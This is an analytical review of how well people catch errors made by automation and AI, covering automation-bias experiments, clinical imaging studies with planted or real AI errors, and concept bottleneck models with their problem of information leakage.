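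The correlation of −.90 is weaker evidence against machine recommendations than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. The capsule experiment scored −.82 and the other −1, for an average of −.91. The capsule experiment also found no harm from going beyond analysis to recommendations. Students who had received recommendations did as well without the program as those who had received only a diagnosis. The harm appeared when the program carried out the actions.

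The meta-analysis also provides limited evidence about catching errors because of how it defined "failure". It measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation had stopped working. People in that situation know they have to take over and need the skill to do so, whereas an overseer who receives a wrong diagnosis has to notice that it is wrong. The icing and command-and-control experiments did test this, but the meta-analysis used only their results from working automation. It also used only the working-automation results from a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury that compared status information with recommendations.

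The meta-analysis did include some cases of following wrong advice, which it treated as signs of poor situation awareness (a weak grasp of what the system was doing). Across 11 experiments, the average correlation between the degree of automation and situation awareness was −.29. Four of the experiments showed no relationship, and two showed better awareness with more automation.

The researchers recorded only whether each difference was significant, because few of the original papers reported the size of their effects. An increase from 30% to 31% in the share of people who made an error would count as much as an increase from 30% to 83%, provided both were significant, while a large difference in a small experiment could count as a tie. The correlations therefore show how consistently automation helped or hurt, but not by how much.

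### Do experts react in the same way?

Most of the people in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Across those four, routine performance improved with more automation for pilots in the icing experiment, showed no relationship with it in two experiments, and got worse in one. Results from students who have practised for a few hours may not carry over to people who have done a job for years.

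Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that designers can always rank systems from less to more automated. Citing a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, they say that several airlines taught their pilots a fixed ladder of automation levels and then abandoned it. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer on and off in different combinations, which can't be ranked on a single ladder.

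In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack theory on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews ran test procedures on the equipment that relieves excess pressure, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness increased when the computer did more, although the theory predicts that it will decrease. The researchers also found neither the predicted change in workload nor the predicted harm to performance when something failed. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

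Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their best argument is that the computer system never failed. A valve in the plant did, and a working computer system ought to help a crew deal with that. To test the theory, the system would have to become unavailable, suggest a wrong step or fail to report something important. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains in normal operation came with worse performance during failures.

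They also object to the measure of awareness. Operators rated how important various readings were in the situation, but an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The reply adds that each version of the experiment had only eight crews, which may be too few to detect a difference in how they handled the failure. A small sample could explain a missing effect but not the rise in measured awareness. The crews' ratings of their own experience did fit the theory that more automation leaves people out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance measures showed no such effect.

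The nuclear experiment provides almost no evidence about whether overseers catch a machine's errors, because the computer system made none. But it does weaken the assumption that experts lose track of a plant whenever a computer does more of the work. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the theory applies to real workplaces is still an open question.

A related idea is to show operators more of what the automation is doing. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a case where designers did the opposite. The aircraft's MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, was meant to work without drawing the pilots' attention. The paper also reviews tests of displays that showed the inner workings of military decision aids. These displays improved performance in some tests but not in others. One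 experiment reported small gains in situation awareness, and another found none.

This is hard to interpret because the displays showed different information, even when their designers followed the same model. Operators may also gain little from knowing an aid's reasoning unless they have something to check it against, such as the shaking of the controls.

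## Do doctors catch an AI's errors better when it reports measurements?

Doctors who read scans can always check an AI's output against the image, which stays on the screen beside it. If measurements are easier to check than verdicts, the difference should appear in medical imaging. Researchers have tested doctors with both kinds of output, but mostly in separate studies, with different errors and different ways of counting them.

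### Wrong verdicts

Radiologists grade mammograms, which are breast X-rays, on a scale called BI-RADS that runs from harmless to highly suspicious. A high category usually leads to a biopsy, so a suggested category is a recommendation. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggested categories presented as the output of an AI. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

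The experiment had no group that read without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out. The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists therefore compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, which probably raised scores. A wrong suggestion probably lowered their scores by less than 60 points compared with no suggestion.

A wrong verdict may also make radiologists search less thoroughly. In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had failed to flag them. In those cases, they also looked less often and for less time. By contrast, most of the space-capsule students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened the right readings but failed to take them in.

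Experience gives some protection against an AI's false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan with and without an AI that marked suspected aneurysms, and on ten of the scans at least one mark was false. Without the AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the spots the AI falsely marked. With the AI, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up scan in 21, up from nine. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

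Everyone could see which spot the AI meant, but eight of the ten false findings were loops or natural widenings in an artery, which take training to tell from an aneurysm. Showing where a finding is therefore doesn't always make it easy to check. Doctors may also act on an error they recognise, since two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark they doubted, for fear of legal trouble.

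Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 fictional, text-only breast cases. Each case had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. Although the estimate was a percentage and so resembled a measurement, the trainees could not check it, and it came with a sentence interpreting it. Trainees in their early years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. Advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

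When the AI's estimate was wrong but trainees still picked the right category, they followed the AI in 19.4% of their decisions about what to do next, or about 18 of 93 cases. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also report that trainees combined a wrong category with the right decision in only 4.3% of cases, and conclude that decisions are more easily swayed than readings. Their totals rule this out. With wrong estimates, trainees made 101 correct decisions but chose only 93 correct categories, so a wrong category with the right decision must have been the more common combination. The 18 cases are still a warning for the measurement design, which relies on people to turn a correct reading into a correct decision.

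These findings don't show that AI verdicts do more harm than good overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish screening trial with almost 106,000 women, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both cases. The evidence of harm comes from smaller or less rigorous studies. Even in the aneurysm experiment, the least experienced radiologists found every real aneurysm with the AI and 69% without it. A designer who removes verdicts to prevent over-reliance could lose gains like these.

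### Correcting an outline of the heart

In an unusually large randomized trial of ejection fraction measurements at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, ten cardiologists assessed 3,495 heart scans, each with an outline of the left ventricle. An AI had drawn 1,740 of the outlines and sonographers had drawn 1,755. The cardiologists could redraw an outline, which changed the ejection fraction. They weren't told whether an AI or a sonographer had drawn it. When asked to guess, they were right for 32% of the scans, wrong for 24% and unsure about the rest.

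The cardiologists changed the ejection fraction by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of the AI's scans and 27.2% of the sonographers'. This is good evidence that the AI's outlines were more accurate. The final figures in the AI group were also closer to those cardiologists had recorded at the original examination, differing by an average of 6.29 points, compared with 7.23 in the sonographer group.

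The 16.8% figure isn't evidence that the cardiologists were good at catching errors, because it depends on both how often the first outline was wrong and how often they noticed. Leaving aside unnecessary changes, they would have changed 16.8% of scans if a fifth of the outlines were wrong and they corrected 84% of those, or if half were wrong and they corrected about a third. The researchers could have told these cases apart by including outlines they knew were wrong, but they didn't. The trial also had no group that saw only a label such as "reduced", so it can't show whether such a label would have led to more or fewer uncaught errors.

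The cardiologists may have relied on whichever outline they received. Their final figure differed from the AI's first estimate by 2.79 points on average, less than half as much as it differed from the figure in the patient's original report. The pattern was similar for the sonographers' outlines. The researchers see this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one is given, though part of it could be because people measured different heartbeats. The cardiologists didn't know which outlines came from the AI, so they can't have been deferring to a machine in particular. In a hospital they would know, and the trial can't show whether knowing would make them more or less careful.

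Few of the corrections would have affected treatment. Doctors consider implanting a defibrillator when the ejection fraction is 35% or lower. The cardiologists made 292 large changes to the AI's estimates, but only 22 of the 1,740 scans crossed that threshold. A doctor who checks every outline spends most of the effort on errors that don't affect this decision.

### Outlines known to be wrong

Radiotherapy is a better test of error-catching because researchers have given doctors outlines with known faults. A bladder changes shape from day to day, so software redraws the treatment target on a fresh scan at the start of a session, and a doctor corrects it. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, picked 13 stretches of outline where two programs differed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks, such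 as bone, showed the correct position. Thirteen physicians then corrected both programs' versions in separate sessions, without knowing which program had drawn them.

This gave 169 pairs of corrected outlines. In 151 pairs (89.4%), the outline that started further from the correct position also ended further from it. If the corrections had removed the programs' influence, this would have happened about half the time. The physicians made the larger change to the worse outline in 119 pairs, so they did notice something was wrong, but they often stopped too soon.

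In the cost model described earlier, a check either finds an error or misses it. But a doctor who corrects an outline can find an error and fix only part of it, which is hardly possible with a yes-or-no verdict. The count of 151 doesn't show how much error remained, because a difference of one millimetre counts as much as one of ten. Guberina and colleagues nevertheless warn that such errors could affect the final treatment.

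The physicians had about ten minutes per case, so they weren't especially rushed, and they had a reference scan beside the new one. Image quality may have been part of the problem. The scans used in the treatment room show soft tissue less clearly than ordinary CT scans, and Polymeri, Johnsson and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison between artificial intelligence-based and manual organ delineations*, suggest that this may have hidden an AI's errors from the doctors in an earlier study.

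Doctors may not agree with the standard measure of an outline's quality, which is how closely it overlaps with a hand-drawn one. Polymeri and colleagues had three radiation oncologists grade 120 outlines drawn by an AI and 120 drawn by hand, all of the prostate, bladder or rectum. The grades for the AI's outlines did not correlate with their overlap. Perhaps the oncologists were poor judges, but overlap can also be a poor guide. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, a study of similar tools, reviewers accepted some bladder outlines with low scores because they were easy to fix, and rejected a lung outline with a high score.

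The oncologists also wanted major changes to 24% of the hand-drawn prostate outlines and would have started again on another 7%. The only independent reference for the edge of a prostate on a CT scan may be little more than another doctor's opinion.

### A dose and a margin

A number can be just as hard to check as an outline. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used a program that plans prostate radiotherapy automatically. Someone first enters the dose and the margin, a border around the target that allows for movement. The researchers made 20 plans and deliberately entered wrong values for five. Some had a dose of 66 gray instead of 60, and some had a margin of 3 mm where the hospital's instructions required 4 to 6 mm. Five physicists reviewed the plans as they normally would, without knowing the experiment's purpose.

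The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and never questioned a correct one. They did much worse on margins. Two never commented on a margin, so they missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 correct margins. The first of these three objected to 18 of the 20 plans, which gives a colleague almost no help in finding the errors.

Checking the margin takes much more work than checking the dose. A physicist can compare a dose of 66 with the 60 in the instructions at a glance. A margin is the gap between two irregular solid shapes, so the physicists had to measure it by hand or redraw it in other software, which produced slightly different borders even when nothing was wrong. For half of the plans, the researchers added a label to the target's name to show whether its margin was standard. This made no difference, apparently because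 nobody expected to find that information in a name.

Humans, not the AI, made these errors, which an automatic system then carried through, and the sample was small, with only five physicists and four wrong margins. But the experiment did plant wrong values and count false alarms. One of the physicists who had ignored margins began to flag them after the researchers drew attention to the issue. A checklist that names the quantity to check may therefore help more than just displaying the quantity, though Court and colleagues did not test a checklist.

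An AI's worst errors may be obvious but rare. In *Extensive upfront validation and testing are needed prior to the clinical implementation*, Justin Roper describes a program that outlined a patient's lower spine as the bladder on an ordinary scan, a mistake any doctor who looked would see. However, *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* argues that failures this large are so rare that human inspectors may miss them, and recommends targeted checks over expert inspection of every outline. This fits the cost model, in which checking stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough.

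Software doesn't get bored in this way, and researchers have planted many wrong outlines to test it. For *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours*, a physicist altered good outlines to create 227 faulty ones, some with a misplaced boundary and others in the wrong position. *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system* also relied mostly on faults introduced by hand. Both papers tested whether a program would detect the faults. Giving the same outlines to doctors would show how well they detect them.

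### Findings, boxes and heatmaps

Some outputs are hard to class as measurements or verdicts. One AI for fetal ultrasound looks for eight separate findings, such as a missing stomach bubble or wrongly placed blood vessels near the heart, and labels each one "suspected" or "not suspected". The findings only inform a diagnosis, but each label is still a yes-or-no judgement, with no quantity that a doctor could check against the image.

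Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, had 13 physicians read 750 images with and without the AI. With the AI, they found 88.5% of the abnormalities, up from 54.2%, and raised fewer false alarms. The AI disagreed with the experts' reference answers in 12% of cases, and the physicians accepted about 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms.

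Those figures are approximate, because the paper's percentages don't add up. It classifies 26% of the AI's errors as misses and 64% as false alarms, which leaves 10% unexplained. The share of false alarms that physicians rejected is also inconsistent: 30% in one place, and 23% and 24% in others. By any of these figures, the physicians corrected less than a third of the AI's errors. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this result.

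The physicians may have agreed with some of the AI's wrong labels without being misled by them. Working alone, they missed almost half of the abnormalities, so they would probably have missed many of the same ones as the AI. But they accepted 76% of the AI's false alarms, while working alone they wrongly reported an abnormality in only about 19% of normal cases. Unless those images were unusually difficult, the labels misled them. Splitting a diagnosis into findings evidently isn't enough to catch an AI's errors when the overseers can't reliably judge the findings themselves.

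In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) studied children with brittle bones, using an AI that draws boxes around suspected fractures. In 86 instances, at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76 of them. The study compared the AI's boxes with what the radiologists had reported before seeing them, so it shows that the radiologists knew more than the AI about these unusual bones, but not that they would reject a wrong box on the screen.

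The second round of the study is more informative. At least eight weeks later, the radiologists read the same 336 images again, this time with the boxes. They raised fewer false alarms, an average of 36 each, down from 59, but also found slightly fewer of the 206 real fractures, 77.1% compared with 79.9%.

The radiologists seem to have judged the AI's boxes better than the places it left unmarked. On average, each radiologist added about 14 fractures that the AI had marked, and 89% of these were real. Only 67% of all the AI's boxes were correct, which suggests that the radiologists could tell many of the correct boxes from the wrong ones. Each also withdrew about 35 fractures that the AI had not marked, and 46% of those were real. A radiologist can check a box by looking at the bone inside it, but no box points to a fracture that the AI missed, just as no program had reported the leaking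 heart valve. The radiologists might have changed some of these answers on a second reading anyway, and the study had no group that read twice without the AI.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing two formats on the same images. The researchers showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, first without AI feedback, then with a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's verdict and its confidence. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

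| What people had seen | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 49.2% | 62.3% |
| X-ray and heatmap | 49.2% | 58.8% |
| X-ray, heatmap and verdict | 62.6% | 57.5% |

The heatmap accounted for most of the harm when the AI was wrong and gave no benefit when it was right. But this is weak evidence against measurements, because a heatmap shows what influenced the AI's verdict, and nobody can check that against the bone. All participants also saw the formats in the same order, many used their phones, and Rainey and colleagues report a statistically significant effect of the feedback only when the AI was right or when the bone was abnormal.

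### A number next to its category

Many programs display both a measurement and a verdict, but even then they can leave out the part a person could check. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, Elnaeem (2026) warns that errors in automatic ultrasound measurements are "numeric, plausible-looking, and therefore dangerous". Elnaeem advises sonographers to confirm that the software has placed its measuring points on the right anatomy and used the right view, and to measure again by hand if in doubt. They can check the placement only if the software shows them the points.

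*Quantitative Glandular Tissue Component Assessment on Breast Ultrasound* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that outlines two kinds of breast tissue and calculates what percentage of the area is glandular. The program then sorts that percentage into four categories, divided at 25%, 50% and 75%. The study's four radiologists saw both the percentage and the category, and could accept or change the category. The AI alone put 117 of the 150 images in the right category.

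| Radiologist's experience | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 113 of 150 | 133 of 150 |
| 6 years | 114 of 150 | 131 of 150 |
| 2 years | 88 of 150 | 114 of 150 |
| 1 year | 68 of 150 | 96 of 150 |

The study doesn't include the number of AI errors each radiologist corrected, but the totals give a minimum. The most experienced radiologist was right 133 times and the AI 117 times, so this radiologist must have corrected at least 16 of the AI's 33 errors. The second must have corrected at least 14. Both did better with the AI than they or the AI did alone.

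The radiologist with one year of experience also improved, but would have done better by accepting every suggestion, and must have rejected at least 21 correct categories. The fetal-ultrasound physicians mostly relied on the AI too much, but this radiologist relied on it too little, and displaying the percentage did not prevent that.

The percentage may have helped the senior radiologists. In 25 of its 33 errors, the AI put an image from the top category into the one below. On average it underestimated images in the top category by about 10 percentage points, so a true 80% might appear as 70%. A radiologist who sees 70% knows that the image is close to the 75% limit and deserves another look, which they couldn't tell from the category alone. But Jiang and colleagues did not test whether anyone used the number this way. All four radiologists read without the AI first and with it four weeks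 later, so practice may also explain some of their improvement.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies showed doctors the same images with the same planted errors, once as measurements and once as verdicts. Each tested either wrong verdicts or faulty outlines. None planted errors in lengths, cell counts or estimates of bone age, all of which software can now produce. Very experienced radiologists scored 45.5% when shown wrong mammogram categories, and the worse outline stayed worse in 89.4% of bladder comparisons, but these figures can't show which format is better because the first counts correct answers and the second counts which of two errors was larger.

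When the mammogram study came out, Dratsch said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) that the team wanted to explore how to present an AI's output so that radiologists engage with it critically.

Heart-scan software would allow a fair test. Researchers could shift the software's outline just far enough that it reports an ejection fraction of 40% when the true value is 50%. Some cardiologists would see the film with the outline and the number, and others would see it with only the label "reduced". Both groups would then face the same error with the same consequences. The researchers would also have to include plenty of correct outlines, because otherwise a cardiologist who distrusted everything, as some of the physicists distrusted margins, would get a perfect score. They would have to record each cardiologist's choice of treatment as well as any corrections,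 because the trainees with the breast cases sometimes read a case correctly and still made the wrong decision.

The main obstacle is probably time. Errors couldn't be much more common than in ordinary practice, or the cardiologists would soon become suspicious. If one scan in 20 had an error, a cardiologist would have to read 400 scans to see 20 errors. That would take six hours at 54 seconds per scan, the typical time cardiologists spent on the AI's scans in the Cedars-Sinai trial.

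## Can a system be built so that its verdict must pass through checkable quantities?

Heart-scan software can calculate the label "reduced" from the ejection fraction because the rule is a single written cut-off. Most diagnoses have no rule that simple, so a designer has to train a network to produce the verdict. The designer can still restrict the network's input to quantities that the overseer also sees. An overseer who has checked those quantities has then, in theory, checked everything about the patient that the verdict depends on.

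### From eye scan to tissue map to referral

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It works on three-dimensional scans of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A first network turns the scan into a map with 15 kinds of label for healthy tissue, signs of disease and flaws in the image. A second network receives only this map and recommends one of four referrals, from "urgent" to "observation only".

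The first network learned from 877 scans in which people had outlined tissues by hand, in only about three of each scan's 128 slices. The second learned from the maps of 14,884 scans, each paired with a diagnosis and referral. On 997 new patients, the system chose the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists working from the same scans. An end-to-end network also got 5.5% wrong, so requiring the referral to go through the map did not reduce accuracy.

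The map also made it easy to find the cause of one serious failure. On scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate rose to 46.6% because the first network had drawn retinal layers that did not exist. The system's five versions of this network produced very different maps of the same eye. The researchers retrained the first network with 152 hand-outlined scans from the new machine and left the second unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients.

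In that case, the researchers already knew something was wrong. De Fauw and colleagues designed a viewer that shows clinicians the map, but their experiment compared the system's referrals with clinicians' own. It did not test whether a clinician who saw a faulty map would overrule the referral.

### Correcting one feature

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a general method for building concept bottleneck models, which use a list of named features instead of a map. With g for the first network and f for the second, an input x gives features c and a verdict y:

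c = g(x)

y = f(c)

One of their systems grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. It first reads ten features, such as bone spurs and how far the space in the joint has narrowed. Suppose, with invented weights and only three features, that f were the sum

grade = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.3 × bone spurs + 0.2 × calcification

and that g reads narrowing as 2, bone spurs as 3 and calcification as 1. The grade is then 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.1. A radiologist notices that the "bone spurs" are a flaw in the image and changes the 3 to 0. The grade drops to 1.2, and the radiologist has not had to regrade the knee or know the weights.

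The real f for knees was a small neural network, so a radiologist could see the grade change but not see why. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general problem in which designers either leave the last step opaque or simplify it and lose accuracy. They report that replacing the last step with a set of small decision trees keeps the accuracy and identifies the features most worth correcting.

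Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist who made no mistakes by replacing the system's values with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two features reduced the typical error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A second system, which identified bird species from 112 features such as wing colour, improved little until they had corrected several groups of features. For this system, they chose the order at random, which probably wasted many corrections. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that choosing well which features to correct could cut the error more than tenfold compared with the usual procedure, for the same number of corrections.

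In simulations in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), perfectly correcting wrong features raised AUC on cancer images by only 0.011 for masses but by 0.139 for lung nodules. AUC is the probability that a system ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The paper notes that perfect correction assumes someone knows which features are wrong.

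*NeRD* (2026) assumes even more. It describes a system that writes out its reasons for a skin diagnosis, and the researchers corrected those reasons only in cases where they knew the diagnosis was wrong, which a doctor could not know. An average of 2.26 corrections in each of 73 cases raised accuracy from 80.76% to 85.82%, so nearly three quarters of the wrong diagnoses remained wrong. Correcting a feature only repairs errors that began in the features, and f can still produce a wrong diagnosis from correct features.

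### Training the two parts together or apart

How well correction works depends on how the two networks learned. In separate training, g learns to match features that people have labelled, and f learns to turn those same human labels into a verdict. In sequential training, f learns from g's output instead. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

error in the verdict + λ × error in the features

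where λ sets how much the features matter. At λ = 0 the system is end-to-end, and its "features" can stand for anything. Koh and colleagues compared all of these:

| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Passing the verdict through the features did not reduce accuracy for knees, probably because radiologists use the same features to assign the grade. For birds, it reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Joint training recovered most of that loss, but correcting the jointly trained system's features did not make its verdicts more accurate. A modified version did respond to correction, but the modification raised its error rate to 22.4%. For knees, a joint system with a very small λ gave slightly worse grades once it received the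 true features. Joint training seems to have gained some of its accuracy by producing feature values that no longer match what their names mean.

Using the features can also limit the loss of accuracy when conditions change. In another test, the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds. The end-to-end network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, while the three feature-based networks got between 48% and 50% wrong.

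### Information hidden in the decimals

Most of these systems represent each feature internally as a probability rather than a yes or no. Suppose g gives bone spurs 0.9 when the knee is also swollen and 0.8 when it is not. A radiologist who reads "bone spurs: yes" will correctly agree both times. But f receives the probabilities, so its verdict can depend on swelling, even though swelling is not on the list of features.

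Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines it as learned features carrying more information about the verdict, or about each other, than the true features do. Its example is a system that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy features, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those features describes. In training, the system may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for the tumour's appearance. A doctor who then corrects that value changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the tumour's appearance.

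In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a system to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two features, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the images. The true value of both features was always no, so a verdict based only on those values should have been right 50% of the time. The system was right 69% of the time. g was trained before the network that gives the verdict, so its training didn't reward it for passing on extra information. Information leaked anyway because g outputs probabilities, which reflect how much an image looks like a 4, and some odd digits look more like a 4 than some even ones do.

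The second demonstration used three independent yes-or-no facts, and the verdict was "yes" if at least two were true. The system had features for only two of the facts. The verdict depends on the third fact whenever those two disagree, so a system with access to only those two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained system reached 0.999, so it must have encoded the third fact in the values of the two features.

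Leakage undermines the purpose of the features, because an overseer can verify that every one is correct and still not know what the verdict is based on. Correcting a feature may even make the verdict worse, since replacing 0.2 with 1 also removes any other information the 0.2 carried.

A network can also predict a feature correctly for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced features back to the images and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. The bird labels may encourage this, since Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same features. A network could do well by recognising the species first and then listing its usual features, so the "measurements" would follow from the verdict. According to *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), networks can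 learn to use the relevant part of the image if the same features don't always appear together in the training images.

### Do the repairs work?

The simplest repair is to round every feature to yes or no before f receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial tasks where the features were useless by design, and accuracy fell to near 50%, as it should have. Parisini and colleagues count a system with rounded features and separate training as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no features carried a good deal of information about an image. Rounding still helps the overseer, because if f receives only the values on the screen, and those values are all true, nothing else about the case can have affected the verdict.

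Other repairs keep the decimals but limit how much information they can carry. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the standard design never imposed such a limit. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty for surplus information during training. In its simulations on birds, accuracy rose steadily as more groups of features were corrected, and systems trained with this penalty were more accurate than the other feature-based systems tested.

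A steady rise is encouraging, but it can't rule out leakage. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), correcting 18 features of skin images raised accuracy by 8.8 points to 82.8%, and inserting wrong values made the diagnoses worse. These results show that the diagnosis depends on the features, but it could also depend on hidden information, so they don't prove the paper's conclusion that its system takes no shortcuts around the features. Parisini and colleagues instead estimate the surplus information directly, and their scores predict better than earlier measures how systems respond to correction.

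Some researchers instead represent each feature by a long list of numbers rather than one. These systems often match end-to-end accuracy. Parisini and colleagues attribute this to leakage and say that the design favours accuracy over interpretability. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) replies that such systems respond to correction at least as well as stricter ones, as long as a correction doesn't erase the extra information and each feature's own information stays in one place. Both can be right, because correcting a feature may well improve a leaky system's verdict, even though an overseer who finds nothing to correct has learned less about whether to accept that verdict than with a stricter system.

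The loss of accuracy therefore persists wherever the list of features is incomplete. Leakage is also most likely there, according to *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). If the right treatment depends on whether a cancer has spread and no feature records this, training can't remove the problem. The designer has to accept a less accurate verdict, let the information leak, or add the missing feature. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage to detect missing features, by having experts look for a feature to add when a system does much better with decimals than with rounded values.

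### What do people do with the features?

A simulated corrector has every true value and is unaffected by fatigue. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested human correctors in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors with expertise in skin disease each diagnosed ten images using a system that showed its verdict and its features, which the doctors could adjust with sliders. The system was right about seven of the ten images.

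Seven of the 12 doctors changed features, making 93 changes on about 32 of the 120 images. Most of the changes left the features at least as accurate as before, but only 14 altered the system's verdict, and its verdicts did not become more accurate. Furby and colleagues think the system and the doctors gave weight to different features. Doctors who made changes got 78.6% of the diagnoses right and the others got 78.0%, a gap too small to be meaningful with 12 people.

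Doctors agreed with the system's first verdict 65.6% of the time on images where they changed a feature, and 81.8% of the time on the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that doctors trusted the system too much when they left the features alone. But doctors could equally have changed features because they already disagreed with the verdict.

In the same paper, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a similar system. Of the 52 who could change its features, 23 did. They kept correcting misread cards throughout the experiment, at about two changes each time, while changes to correctly read cards became rarer. This suggests that people can find wrong features when the features are as plain as a card's value, but making changes did not significantly improve their play.

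*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. The system used six features for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Each person judged ten items, two of which the system got wrong.

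| What people saw | Emails correct | Birds correct | Birds correct when the AI was right | Birds correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Verdict | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Verdict and features | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Verdict and features they could change | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the other columns, and rounding could shift them by four or five points.

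The features helped people resist wrong verdicts on emails. When the AI misclassified an email, people who could see the features but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict. There was no sign of this effect for birds, where the features mainly made people more willing to accept correct verdicts. When the AI misclassified a bird, people did no better with any form of help than without it, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

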